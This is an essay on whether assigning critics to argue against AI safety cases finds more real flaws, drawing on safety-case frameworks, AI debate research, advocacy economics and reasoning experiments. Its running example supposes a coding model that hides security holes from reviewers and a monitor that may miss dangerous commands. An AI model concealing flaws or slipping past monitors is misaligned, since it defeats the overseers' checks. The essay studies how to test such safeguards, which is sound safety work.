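# Does arguing both sides improve adversarial critique of safety arguments?

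## What does it mean to argue an assigned side, and what counts as a real flaw?

A safety argument is reasoning, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have written such arguments for nuclear plants and aircraft for decades, and AI developers have recently started to write them for their models. One way to look for flaws in a safety argument is to give a critic an assigned position, meaning a side to argue regardless of belief, as in a debating club. A critic assigned to attack the argument may notice problems that a friendlier reader would miss, but may also raise objections that sound damaging and prove wrong as soon as an engineer checks them.

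### A small safety argument and where it can break

Take an invented example. A company wants its programmers to work with an AI model that writes code and runs commands. Its safety team offers this argument:

- Top claim: the model is safe enough for the company's programmers to use on the live product.
- Supporting claim A: the model cannot hide a security hole in code so well that human reviewers miss it.
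- Supporting claim B: monitoring software blocks any dangerous command the model tries to run.
- Evidence: in 200 tests the model tried to hide a hole, and reviewers found it every time. In 300 more tests the model issued a dangerous command, and the monitor blocked all 300.

Once the team writes this out in full, it has a safety case, which is a documented safety argument laid out as claims, the reasoning that links them, and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) applies this layout, which engineers call claims-arguments-evidence, to AI. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) add that a case must state its objectives and the scope within which it holds. The scope here is a group of programmers at one company, so the case does not support a public release.

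The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks. Feakins and colleagues criticize how AI developers have borrowed the idea. Older industries start the case when design starts and revise it until the system retires, whereas AI developers mostly use it to justify a release after the model exists. They warn that a badly made case can become a rubber stamp, which is one reason to want a determined critic.

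The critic produces a defeater, which is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence in a safety case. In *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, Goodenough (2015) names a type of defeater for each target. A rebutting defeater attacks a claim. For example, if the model wiped a customer database during last month's trial, the top claim looks false. An undermining defeater attacks evidence. For example, the reviewers in the 200 tests may have known that every file contained a hole, which nobody tells them in ordinary work. An undercutting defeater attacks an inference. Even if claims A and B are both true, the top claim does not follow, because the model could bring the product down with a plain coding mistake, without hiding anything or running a forbidden command.

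Usage varies a little. In *Assurance 2.0*, a framework for building and testing such cases, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) use "undercutting" for inadequate evidence, whereas Goodenough would call this "undermining" if the evidence itself is unsound. In *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) write defeaters as clauses that begin with "unless". For example, a drone's battery holds enough charge for the flight unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated. This phrasing helps more than the labels do because it gives an engineer something to check.

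Investigation distinguishes a real flaw from a shallow objection. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) describe this process in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*. A critic attaches a doubt, called a defeater, to some part of the case. The doubt may be vague at first, and someone then investigates and sharpens it. If the investigation sustains the defeater, the developer must change the case, and possibly the system, or openly accept a small remaining risk. If the investigation refutes it, the original case stands.

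A real flaw is a defect that, once checked, weakens the argument's conclusion or its support. The reviewers' advance warning is a real flaw if it happened, even if the model later proves harmless, because the 200 successes are then much weaker evidence than the company thought. A shallow objection may persuade a judge but, once checked, does not weaken the argument. Suppose a critic protests that the company's own staff ran the tests and wanted the model to pass. Many listeners would find that damning, but an engineer then discovers that an outside laboratory designed and scored every test. The objection is shallow even though the critic had a fair reason to raise it. Calling it shallow describes what the check found and implies nothing about the critic's honesty or intelligence.

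The line between a real flaw and a weak objection is not always clear. Bloomfield and colleagues leave it to human judgment whether a defeater damages the part of the case it targets, and two competent engineers can disagree. Some objections are too vague for anyone to check. For that reason, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, want every challenge to include its rationale, scope and estimated severity, partly to keep out frivolous ones.

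### Five arrangements that people confuse

"Arguing the other side" can describe at least five ways of organising criticism. They need different comparisons, and a result about one may not apply to another.

| Arrangement | What the critic does | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed assigned side | Argues one side throughout, whatever they believe | Similar people, with the same hours and documents, who argue the side they believe |
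| Switch-side debate | Argues for a motion on some occasions and against it on others | The same amount of practice on one side only |
| Devil's advocate | Argues, by appointment, against the view their group prefers | Groups with no appointed opponent, and groups in which one member sincerely disagrees |
| Counter-case | Writes a structured argument that a safety case does not justify its conclusion | The same reviewers' hours spent on an ordinary list of defeaters |
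| Free review | Reads the case and reports whatever verdict seems right | The developer's own check of the case |

Reviewers in every row need equal hours, because a second careful reading usually turns up something, whoever does it. An experiment that compares an assigned attacker with no reviewer at all counts the benefit of the extra reading as a benefit of the assignment. The best comparison for an assigned attacker of a safety case is often the free reviewer in the bottom row.

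The arrangements also differ in what researchers can measure. With a fixed assigned side, they can collect the objections and check them. With switch-side debate, they can also test whether people who have argued both sides become better critics of arguments they have never seen. A devil's advocate's objections may improve or worsen the group's decision, so researchers need to measure the decision as well as check the objections. The comparison with sincere disagreement, or authentic dissent, matters because a group may listen differently when it knows its opponent is playing a part.

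For Bloomfield and Rushby, a counter-case is a full case for the opposite of the top claim, which in the coding example means arguing that the model is unsafe. In the table's looser sense, the reviewers need only argue that the company has not shown the model to be safe. Missing evidence can be enough to establish that, but it cannot by itself show that the model is dangerous. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, wrote three counter-cases in this looser sense and a list of defeaters.

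Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving the counter-case to a different team, whose viewpoint might yield defeaters that the authors did not expect. They warn that a team that builds its own argument from scratch may produce defeaters with no bearing on the original case. They propose starting from the existing case instead, turning its claims into possible defeaters and the defeaters it has already answered into claims.

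Two concepts from psychology, motivated reasoning and myside bias, explain why people assign sides. Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by the conclusion a person wants to reach. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, contrasts it with reasoning aimed at accuracy, and stresses that people reach the conclusion they want only if they can justify it in a way that looks reasonable. Myside bias is the tendency to produce and favour arguments for one's own view. It differs from belief bias, which *Reading Conflicting Socio-Scientific Issue Texts* describes as the influence of how plausible a conclusion already seemed.

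Kunda's definition of a motive covers any preference about the outcome of a reasoning task, so a critic who is assigned to attack an argument and wants to win also has a motive, at least while the task lasts. The assignment may change which conclusion the critic prefers without making the critic more neutral.

### Debate between AI systems

Much of the experimental work on assigned positions now uses language models. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed AI debate, a protocol in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a judge who is usually less capable than they are. In this version, both systems see a question, state an answer, and then take turns making short statements. The judge picks a winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

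"AI Safety via Debate" gives a toy example about choosing a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska, the other proposes Bali, and the judge leans towards Bali. The first debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Unanswered, this would settle the matter, but the second debater points out that an express service takes two weeks. If two weeks is soon enough, the passport objection was shallow, and the judge learned this only because the second debater had a reason to answer it. When a critic attacks a safety case that nobody is defending, the judge hears no such answer.

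The judge may be a person or a weaker model. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the judges were people who answered questions about a story they had not read. The debaters had read it and could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges could ask questions and chose when to stop. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round to account for their time. A judge who reached 90% after two extra rounds scored about −0.25.

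Michael and colleagues also introduced consultancy, the comparison protocol in which a single AI system (or a person standing in for one) argues for one answer to a judge who asks questions. A coin toss decides whether that answer is right. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, caution that consultancy is probably easy to beat, since the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. They add a second baseline in which the judge answers without help. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) explains that this baseline is needed because a judge may already know the answer, and debate should get credit only for the improvement.

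In most of these experiments, the debaters don't choose their side. Kenton and colleagues also tried open debate, in which one debater argues the answer it prefers and the other is assigned the opposite. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes debate before a judge from methods, also called "debate", in which several models discuss a problem and then vote, with no judge to persuade.

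The usual score in an AI debate is judge accuracy, the share of questions on which the judge picks the right answer. This is useful, but it doesn't measure how many flaws the debaters found. A judge can pick the right answer even if half of the winner's objections were shallow. The tasks also guarantee that exactly one of two answers is correct, while a safety argument can have ten defects and still reach a true conclusion.

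### Hits, false alarms and the time it takes to check

Scoring a critic directly starts with counting hits, which are objections that identify a real flaw, and false alarms, which are objections that fail the check. Recall is the fraction of real flaws that the critic found. Precision is the number of real flaws found divided by the number of objections raised, provided that no two objections describe the same flaw.

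In another invented example, a safety argument has 10 flaws. Ana raises 8 objections, of which 5 are real. Ben raises 30, of which 7 are real. An engineer needs one hour to check each objection.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Objections | 8 | 30 |
| Hits | 5 | 7 |
| False alarms | 3 | 23 |
| Recall | 5/10 = 50% | 7/10 = 70% |
| Precision | 5/8 = 62.5% | 7/30 ≈ 23% |
| Hours to check everything | 8 | 30 |
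| Hours per real flaw | 1.6 | about 4.3 |

Ben finds more real flaws, but Ana's list wastes less of the engineer's time, so which of them is more useful depends on how much time the engineer has. In one eight-hour day, the engineer can check Ana's whole list and confirm 5 flaws. Eight hours on Ben's list, taken in random order, would confirm about 1.9 on average (8 × 7/30). The engineer would need about 21 hours on Ben's list to expect 5 confirmed flaws (5 ÷ (7/30)), and would expect more from Ben than from Ana only after that.

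Ben does better when checks are quicker. If each takes ten minutes, he overtakes Ana after about three and a half hours. If each requires rerunning a week of tests, he needs 21 weeks to overtake her, and the product may have shipped by then.

Whether the extra checking is worthwhile also depends on the stakes. Ben's full list yields 2 more flaws than Ana's but requires 22 more checks, or 11 for each extra flaw. That is clearly worthwhile for a model that could do severe harm, but doubtful for a tool that sorts holiday photographs.

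Leaving objections unchecked can also do harm. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a claim as unsupported until someone has refuted or sustained every defeater against it, and the doubt spreads upward to the top claim. Ben's 23 false alarms could therefore hold up a sound case for days. A hurried decision-maker who skips the checks and goes by how convincing the objections sound could reject a good system outright.

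Simple counts treat all flaws alike, so they overrate Ana if only Ben found the one flaw that defeats the top claim. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a counter-case needs only one strong defeater to succeed. Sorting the objections by likely importance before checking them would help Ben most, because his list mixes many weak objections with the good ones. The company could also hire both critics. Their hits add up to 12 and there are only 10 flaws, so they must share at least 2, and together they find between 7 and 10.

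The total of 10 is the least realistic part of the example. Nobody knows how many flaws a real safety case contains, so nobody can compute a critic's true recall on one. Researchers can plant errors in a document and count how many a critic finds, but planted errors may be easier to spot than accidental ones, or differ from them in other ways. Measuring precision doesn't require knowing the total, but someone has to check every objection the critic raises.

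## Why might an assigned opponent find what a sincere reviewer misses, or the reverse?

Searching a safety argument for flaws is hard work, and a reviewer who gains nothing by finding one may stop early. Supporters of assigning sides think that a critic who is trying to win will keep looking. Others worry that a critic who doesn't believe the objections will look in the wrong places, or stop caring whether the objections are true. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have addressed different parts of this dispute, mostly with courts, committees and everyday arguments in mind.

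### Paying two people to argue one side each

*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) offers an economic explanation of why courts and governments employ people to argue for a single cause when they could hire one person to investigate both sides. A client can more easily promise a lawyer a fee for winning than a fee for good evidence, because nobody can describe the evidence in advance. The reward for gathering information therefore often depends on the decision that follows.

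Suppose the company with the coding model is running a limited trial. It can extend the model to every team, withdraw it, or continue the trial. There may be evidence for extending and, independently, evidence for withdrawing. If only one kind turns up, the company acts on it. If both or neither turn up, the company continues the trial. Looking for either kind takes a day and succeeds 60% of the time.

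The company first hires one investigator, who earns a fee if the company extends or withdraws the model. It pays nothing if the trial carries on, because a fee for continuing would reward an investigator who did nothing. One day's search for one kind of evidence gives the investigator a 60% chance of the fee. If the investigator spends a second day searching for the other kind, the investigator earns the fee only if exactly one search succeeds, which happens 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. The chance falls because the second search may turn up evidence that cancels what the first found. No fee is large enough to make the second day worthwhile, so the investigator searches one side and stops.

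Now the company hires two advocates, one for extending and one for withdrawing, and pays each only if their own side wins. An advocate who searches wins if they find evidence and their opponent doesn't, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 = 24%. A fee of about 4.2 days' pay (1 ÷ 0.24) just covers the day's work on average. At that fee, both advocates search, and the company gets both kinds of evidence for an average of two days' pay.

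Let x be the chance that a search succeeds, K its cost and w the fee. To a single investigator, one search is worth xw − K and two are worth 2x(1 − x)w − 2K. The second search pays only if x(1 − 2x)w is greater than K, which is impossible when x is one half or more. At x = 0.4 it is possible but expensive, because the fee has to be 12.5 days' pay. The investigator earns that fee 48% of the time, so the company spends an average of six days' pay on two days of work, which would still cost only two days' pay with two advocates.

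The advantage disappears if the company can pay for findings directly. A bounty of K/x for each piece of evidence, or about 1.7 days' pay when x is 0.6, would persuade one investigator to search both sides. Safety teams can often arrange something like this, since an engineer can confirm a reported flaw before the bounty is paid. Many reviewers are also salaried and want to get the answer right, unlike an investigator who is paid only when the company changes course.

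The model differs from a safety review in a bigger way. *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003), which extends the model, assumes that agents can neither forge nor hide evidence. The example above shares this assumption, which leaves no room for shallow objections. The model therefore gives a reason to expect assigned critics to search more, but not to expect their objections to survive a check.

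Advocates look worse than impartial reviewers if they can hide evidence. An attacker may discover that the safety team later reran a suspicious test properly, but has no reason to mention it. If the defender has missed the rerun, the company may continue the trial when it should have extended the model's use. An impartial reviewer would probably have reported the rerun.

Beniers and colleagues ask whether an employer should have the two sides search at the same time or in turn. If they search at the same time and one finds evidence early, the other can no longer win and may give up. To prevent this, the employer has to pay for a draw too, which sometimes rewards people who did nothing. If the sides take turns, the employer can see what the first one found before setting the second one's reward. This saves money but either delays the decision or leaves less time for each search. Safety reviews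 are mostly done in turn already, because the developer writes the case before anyone attacks it.

Other economists have compared advocates with a neutral investigator, with mixed results. Shin (1996), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, finds that hearing two opposed parties is strictly better, even when the arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are. Kim (2014), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures with Information Acquisition*, finds that advocates put in more effort, but that either system can be more accurate, depending on the circumstances.

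Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, find that neither the adversarial nor the inquisitorial system is better in general. In their model, an adversarial court compares the most favourable piece of evidence from each side, while an idealised neutral judge averages the evidence. This difference may favour advocates in safety cases, because one serious flaw can defeat the top claim and averaging could hide it.

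### Lax with one's own arguments, exacting with other people's

Psychologists have a different reason to expect more from an opponent. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber propose the argumentative theory of reasoning, which holds that the function of reasoning is to persuade others and to evaluate their arguments. A speaker benefits from noticing favourable evidence, so myside bias helps them persuade even though it distorts their own beliefs. A listener benefits from being hard to fool. The theory therefore predicts that people will be lax with their own arguments and exacting with other people's.

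If this is right, the team that wrote a safety case is badly placed to check it, and somebody else should. That person may not need an assigned side, because a reviewer who didn't write the case should already be fairly demanding about it. Assigning a side would help most with reviewers who agree with the conclusion from the start, such as employees who hope the product will ship, because they may treat the company's argument as their own.

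The theory also implies that an assigned critic will be lax about the objections, because they are the critic's own arguments. Such a critic might find more flaws in the safety case but be a poor judge of which objections are good. The safety case's author has every reason to be exacting and may be the best person to check them, if willing to concede when an objection holds up. Mercier and Sperber think that argument works well among people who disagree but share an interest in the truth.

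Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, agrees with the argumentative theory that reasoning may have evolved for argument. He thinks people then came to use it for reflection and for decisions with serious consequences. A careful reviewer working alone may therefore do better than the theory suggests.

### Objections from people who believe them

John Stuart Mill made the classic case for sincere critics in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought students should hear opposing arguments from people "who defend them in earnest, and do their very utmost for them," and not only from their own teachers, who put the arguments in their own words and attach refutations. A safety team that lists possible objections to its own case and then answers them is in much the same position as those teachers.

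A sincere critic's belief may also rest on evidence that an assigned critic lacks. An engineer may think the company's monitoring software is unreliable because it failed last month, and an assigned critic may never learn of that failure. The engineer may also keep pressing after the assigned critic has done enough to satisfy the boss. But sincere critics have a myside bias of their own, and may cling to an objection after it has failed a fair check. Psychologists have compared appointed dissenters with sincere ones in experiments, so there is evidence on this part of the dispute.

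Mill accepted stand-ins when an important truth had no real opponents. He wanted people to imagine opponents and give them the strongest arguments a skilled devil's advocate could invent. A company whose whole safety team believes its product is safe often has no real opponents of that view on staff. Unless it is willing to look for doubters outside, its choice is often between an appointed critic and no critic.

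The philosopher Agnes Callard takes up a different objection, about trust. In an essay for *The Point* (2019), she recalls a college class in 1993 that was deciding whether to allow comments made "just for the sake of argument". Playing devil's advocate herself, she argued that conversation depends on sincerity, and that nobody should have to take seriously a person who doesn't believe what she is saying. The class agreed and banned devil's advocacy for the rest of the year.

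She sincerely believes that groups need a devil's advocate. People in groups often care more about getting along than about finding the truth, and they tend to discuss what most of them already know. A devil's advocate isn't trying to agree with anyone, so they are well placed to look for information that only one or two members have. In the coding company, they might ask the testers how they ran the 200 tests and learn that the reviewers knew every file contained a hole.

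Callard's main example is the Catholic Church, which from the sixteenth century appointed an official to argue against each proposed saint. Pope John Paul II weakened this role in 1983, and the Church canonized more people during his papacy than in the previous four hundred years. Callard concludes that the process became less rigorous. The numbers fit that conclusion but don't establish it, because a pope who wanted more saints could have produced the same increase, and nobody can check which of the new saints were mistakes.

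Whether the trust objection matters for a safety review depends on what the critic asks people to believe. If a critic says that the monitor crashed on her own laptop, listeners have to rely on her honesty. If she says that the 300 monitor tests included no commands sent over a network, her sincerity doesn't matter, because anyone can open the test files and look. It matters again when nobody has time to look, since people can then be misled as they were in the 1993 class, where a good speaker persuaded a roomful of people to adopt a rule she thought was wrong.

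Callard accepts that this is a danger. She thinks self-appointed devil's advocates tend to go too far because they have no official role to limit them, and she counts her younger self as one of them.

### Opposing someone without wanting to beat them

Much of this dispute conflates taking the opposing side with wanting to win. Stevens and Cohen (2020) distinguish the two in *Angelic Devil's Advocates and the Forms of Adversariality*. A person with an adversarial attitude argues to win. A person who takes an adversarial stance accepts a role set against someone else's, such as opponent or prosecutor, and looks for reasons on that side. The adversarial function is raising objections and criticisms, which people can do without taking sides.

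Stevens and Cohen's ideal critic, the "angelic devil's advocate", takes an opponent's stance without an opponent's attitude, like a sparring partner who punches hard but wants the boxer to improve. They think very few people can do this reliably. Some critics get caught up in winning, partly because losing an argument in public makes them look foolish. Others have no stake and don't try very hard. Stevens and Cohen warn that a half-hearted attack gives a false sense that the argument has passed a test. A company could make this worse by citing the attack as evidence in its safety case.

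The philosophers Bailin and Battersby would rather drop opposing roles and have everyone in a discussion share the job of raising objections, as colleagues do when solving a problem together. Stevens and Cohen (2018), in *The Attraction of the Ideal has no Traction on the Real*, agree that cooperation is the right default. Their example is a couple arguing about who should walk the dog on a cold, wet night. One of them remembers that the other chased a raccoon away from the garbage the night before. Mentioning this would be fair but could lose the argument, so a person who wants to stay in bed keeps quiet.

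Even so, Stevens and Cohen think that an adversarial stance sometimes serves the truth better, because people are biased and often argue with others who won't cooperate. Their later paper adds that people reason harder when they expect somebody to attack what they say. In a safety review, the team making the case may therefore fix its weak points before the opponent sees it. The opponent would then find fewer flaws, and a researcher who counted only those flaws would conclude that assigning an opponent had failed.

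### When is it worth raising an objection?

A critic who has thought of a possible flaw still has to decide whether to mention it. Suppose the critic gains b if the judge upholds the objection, loses c if the judge rejects it, and gets nothing for staying silent. If q is the chance that the judge upholds it, speaking is worth qb − (1 − q)c on average. This is positive when

q > c / (b + c).

With b = 1 and c = 0.25, the threshold is 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 0.2, so the critic should raise an objection whenever its chance of success is above 20%. With c = 0, the threshold is zero, and a critic who cares only about the reward raises every objection that has any chance of success.

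The reasoning so far concerns what the judge will accept, which may differ from what is true. Suppose the judge upholds false objections 30% of the time. The critic then gains 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.125 on average by knowingly raising a false objection. To deter such objections, the company could raise the penalty above 0.43 (0.3 ÷ 0.7) or find a judge who upholds fewer than 20% of false objections.

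The critic usually isn't sure whether an objection is right. The next table gives the lowest probability of being right at which the critic should still raise it, assuming that b is 1 and that the judge upholds 90% of real flaws.

| Share of false objections the judge upholds | Penalty c = 0.25 | Penalty c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% (raises everything) | 33% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 50% |

Higher penalties deter shallow objections but also some useful ones. With the more accurate judge and a penalty of 1, a critic who sees a 40% chance of a catastrophic flaw says nothing, which would be a serious failure in a safety review.

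Which objections the company wants to hear depends on how long they take to check and how serious the flaws might be. If a check takes one hour and finding a real flaw is worth 20 hours of the engineer's time, any objection with more than a 5% chance of being right is worth checking. If the judge never errs, a penalty of about 0.05 would lead the critic to apply the same standard. So when flaws are serious and checks are quick, the company should set a small penalty and put its effort into checking well.

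An assignment probably changes both b and c. Free reviewers may gain little from finding a flaw and may annoy colleagues by reporting one. If b is 0.2 and c is 0.8, they speak only when they expect at least an 80% chance of success. An appointed attacker gets credit for objections and rarely gets blamed for a bad one, since attacking was the job. *Diabolical devil's advocates and the weaponization of illocutionary force* (Terzian and Corbalán, 2024) describes a nastier version of this protection. It compares some devil's advocacy to trolling and examines how far people who do it can plausibly deny what they meant. If anyone can say "I was only playing devil's advocate" after a bad objection, c is close to zero.

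Many people also dislike saying things they believe to be false, which acts as an extra penalty on insincere objections. A debating role may remove some of this discomfort, because everyone knows the speaker didn't choose the side. The calculation is especially clear for AI critics trained by reward, because their developers set b and c as numbers.

### Predictions that the evidence can test

These accounts disagree about what should happen when an assigned critic and a free reviewer spend equal hours on the same safety argument.

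| Account | Expected result | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dewatripont and Tirole | Assigned critics search more and find more real flaws, but the gap closes if free reviewers earn a bounty for each confirmed flaw | Free reviewers search just as much without a bounty |
| Mercier and Sperber | Attackers find flaws that supporters of the case miss, and overrate their own objections | Attackers judge their own objections as strictly as they judge the case |
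| Mill | Sincere doubters find more serious flaws than assigned critics do | Assigned critics do equally well |
| Callard | An appointed advocate brings out facts that few members of the group knew | The advocate repeats what everyone knew |
| Stevens and Cohen | Critics who badly want to win raise more shallow objections, and critics with no stake find little | The critic's attitude makes no difference |
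| Reporting threshold | Assigned critics raise more objections, and a smaller share of them are real | Changes in penalties or judges don't affect what critics raise |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. Better searching and a lower threshold for raising a concern are the hardest to tell apart, because both can produce a longer list with more real flaws in it. The difference matters because, if assignment only lowers the threshold, a company could get the same benefit by asking its ordinary reviewers to report every suspicion.

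One way to tell whether the assignment improves the search for flaws or makes critics more willing to speak is to have all the critics rank their objections and then check the same number from each. If the assigned critics' top eight objections contain more real flaws than the free reviewers' top eight, the assignment has probably improved the search. If both contain the same number, and the extra flaws all come from further down the list, the assignment has mostly made people more willing to speak.

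## Do people find more flaws when they have a reason to look for them?

A company that appoints someone to attack its safety argument tells that person to argue that a claim is false, but this doesn't make the critic want the claim to be false or imagine in detail that it is. Wanting, arguing and imagining may each affect how well a person searches for flaws, and psychologists have mostly tested them separately. Participants worked on puzzles, fictional court cases and old wars, and none had to find flaws in a safety argument. Some of the puzzles have right answers, so the researchers could tell real errors from false alarms.

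### People who want a claim to be false

Some of the clearest evidence on how motivation affects the search for flaws comes from the Wason selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. People are given the rule that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other, and are asked to turn over only the cards that could show whether it holds. The right choices are E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. The 4 can't break it, because consonants may have even numbers too. Only about 20% of people usually get this right. Most of the others turn over the 4, ignore the 7, or do both.

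The coding company's claim that its monitor blocks every dangerous command has the same form. Suppose an auditor has four log entries, each missing either the type of command or the monitor's decision: a dangerous command, a harmless command, a command that the monitor blocked, and a command that it let through. The auditor needs to check the dangerous command and the one that got through. Checking the blocked command can't reveal a miss, though it is tempting. The company's 300 tests all began with dangerous commands, so nobody has examined what the monitor lets through in ordinary work.

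Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, predicted that people would do better at this task if they disliked what the rule they were testing implied. The researchers used a questionnaire to class 44 Cornell undergraduates as high or low in "emotional lability", meaning how strong and changeable their emotions were. They then gave each student a rule to test about a group of monks and rabbis. About half the students, chosen at random, got the rule that everyone low in lability had died early, and the rest got the same rule about everyone high in it. Of the 24 students whose own type the rule linked to early death, 11 (46%) chose the right two cards, compared with 2 of the other 20 (10%).

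In a second experiment, 80 students chose which cards to turn over to test stereotypes such as "All women are bad drivers". Of the 31 who faced an unflattering stereotype about their own group, 52% chose the right cards, compared with 16% of the other 49. Knowing the group well doesn't explain the difference, since only 14% of students who tested a flattering stereotype about their own group chose correctly. Students could choose as many cards as they liked, but an unnecessary card made the answer wrong, so the threatened students were better at picking the relevant cards and not just readier to turn over more of them. This counts against the idea that motivation only makes a critic more willing to object.

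Dawson and colleagues suggest that people ask "Can I believe this?" about a claim they like and "Must I believe this?" about one they don't. The second question is stricter, so people asking it look for exceptions. In other experiments, the same researchers found that people who disliked a claim usually came to accept it if the evidence was solid. If that holds generally, a critic with a real stake in the outcome won't necessarily cling to shallow objections.

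These are small experiments with one kind of puzzle, and the researchers doubt that the threatened students learned anything they could use on the next puzzle. *The Wished-For Always Wins Until the Winner Was Inevitable All Along*, a later study, used a variant of the task with claims about the 2012 US presidential election, such as that the incumbent always wins in a year when unemployment drops. How people reasoned depended jointly on their ideology, which candidate the claim favoured, and whether they answered before or after the vote, so the result is hard to read as a straightforward replication.

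An assigned critic usually lacks the personal motive that Dawson's threatened students had. An engineer who will have to repair the live product at night has a personal reason to look for flaws in the safety argument before the company acts on it, while a critic from another department may lose nothing whether the argument is right or wrong.

### Arguments that seem to be someone else's

People may become more critical even when their motive is weaker than fear of an early death. The argumentative theory of reasoning predicts that people will judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested this in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* by using the same argument both as a person's own and as someone else's.

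Experimenters asked 237 people online to solve five short logic problems and explain each answer. The participants then saw the problems again, each with an answer and explanation that supposedly came from somebody else, and could change their own answers. On one problem, the experimenters replaced each participant's answer with a different one and presented the participant's real answer and explanation as another person's. When the experimenters later described the trick, 53% of participants said they had noticed it. Among the rest, 56% had rejected their own argument.

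They were also somewhat selective, rejecting 42 of the 64 arguments for wrong answers (66%) and 18 of the 44 for right answers (41%). If each rejection counts as an objection, their recall was 66% and their precision was 70% (42 of 60). Rejecting arguments at random would have given a precision of about 59%, the share of arguments that supported wrong answers.

In a second experiment, with 174 people, the experimenters first asked for a quick answer and then for a justification, with a chance to change the answer. On the problem that the experimenters later manipulated, people abandoned 13% of their right answers and 17% of their wrong ones while justifying them. That difference is too small to mean much, so writing out the argument did almost nothing to expose mistakes. When participants saw their own arguments a few minutes later, presented as a stranger's work, they rejected 69% of those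 for wrong answers and 43% of those for right ones, nearly the same result as in the first experiment.

Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out that the analysis was weakened by leaving out the people who noticed the trick, who tended to have done well on the problems. Some of those who remained may not have been paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers.

The result is better evidence for giving a safety case to an outside reader than for assigning that reader a side. Trouche and colleagues' participants believed that the opposing answer was their own, whereas an assigned critic knows that the position came from the boss. A reviewer who was not assigned a side but happens to disagree with the safety case is more like those participants.

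### People whose job is to argue that a claim is false

In several experiments that Dawson and colleagues review, just telling participants to try to falsify the rule in the Wason task, or to think like a police officer looking for lawbreakers, generally raised scores only a little. Fiedler and Hertel got a bigger improvement in 1994 by adding a reason for suspicion. Participants tested the rule that anyone who takes a certain drug becomes immune to AIDS, and read that the drug's maker might be disreputable. About 35% chose the right cards, compared with the usual 20% and with 46% and 52% of Dawson's threatened students, though the experiments differ in too many ways to rank these results reliably.

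In earlier work on the Wason task, offering money for a right answer did little to improve performance. This complicates the economists' advice to pay for confirmed flaws. A bounty helps a reviewer who knows where to look but hasn't bothered, while most people who fail the Wason task are trying but look at the wrong card.

The experiment closest to assigning a critic comes from law. In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings* (Lind, Thibaut and Walker, 1973), 104 first-year law students investigated a tavern fight in which one friend had stabbed another, perhaps in self-defence. Half of the students acted as advocates for one of the two men, and part of their pay depended on winning. The other half were told to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and their pay didn't depend on the verdict. In each of five rounds, students could buy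 facts with points they were otherwise supposed to save, and each extra fact took more points than the last. The experimenters controlled what share of the facts helped an advocate's side, and they offered neutral students similar mixtures.

The next table gives the average number of facts students bought, combining those who expected an advocate as their opponent with those who expected a neutral investigator.

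| Share of facts on the advocate's side | Advocates | Neutral investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26.0 | 20.3 |
| 50% | 21.0 | 22.6 |
| 75% | 18.3 | 23.0 |

Only the difference in the top row is statistically significant. Advocates searched harder when the facts were against them, buying about 28% more than neutral investigators did. When the facts were balanced or favourable, being assigned a side did not detectably increase searching. This only partly fits Dewatripont and Tirole's model in *Advocates*, in which an advocate has a motive to search in any case that is still open.

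A critic who attacks a well-made safety case is in the top row, because most of what they find supports the developer. The extra searching is valuable there, since a free reviewer might approve an unusually good case without looking closely. A critic who attacks a bad case soon has plenty of objections and may stop. If the first three concern sloppy paperwork, the critic may never get to a fourth, that the tests never covered commands sent over a network.

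However, the advocates passed on almost no evidence against their own client, while neutral investigators gave the judge nearly the same mixture of facts as they had found. When two advocates faced each other and the facts were split 25 to 75, the judge heard a split of about 36 to 64, which made the weaker side look stronger than it was. The advocates also didn't give the judge more information. In these lopsided cases, a pair of advocates presented about 18 different facts between them, compared with about 20 for a pair of neutral investigators, and the difference wasn't reliable.

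Lind and colleagues see some merit in this tilt. The first facts investigators find may be unrepresentative, and an advocate who keeps searching for evidence for the losing side can correct for this. But when the first facts are representative, the extra searching makes a strong case look weaker than it should. In a safety review, this means an assigned critic's list of objections is a poor guide to the argument's overall strength, even if every objection is true.

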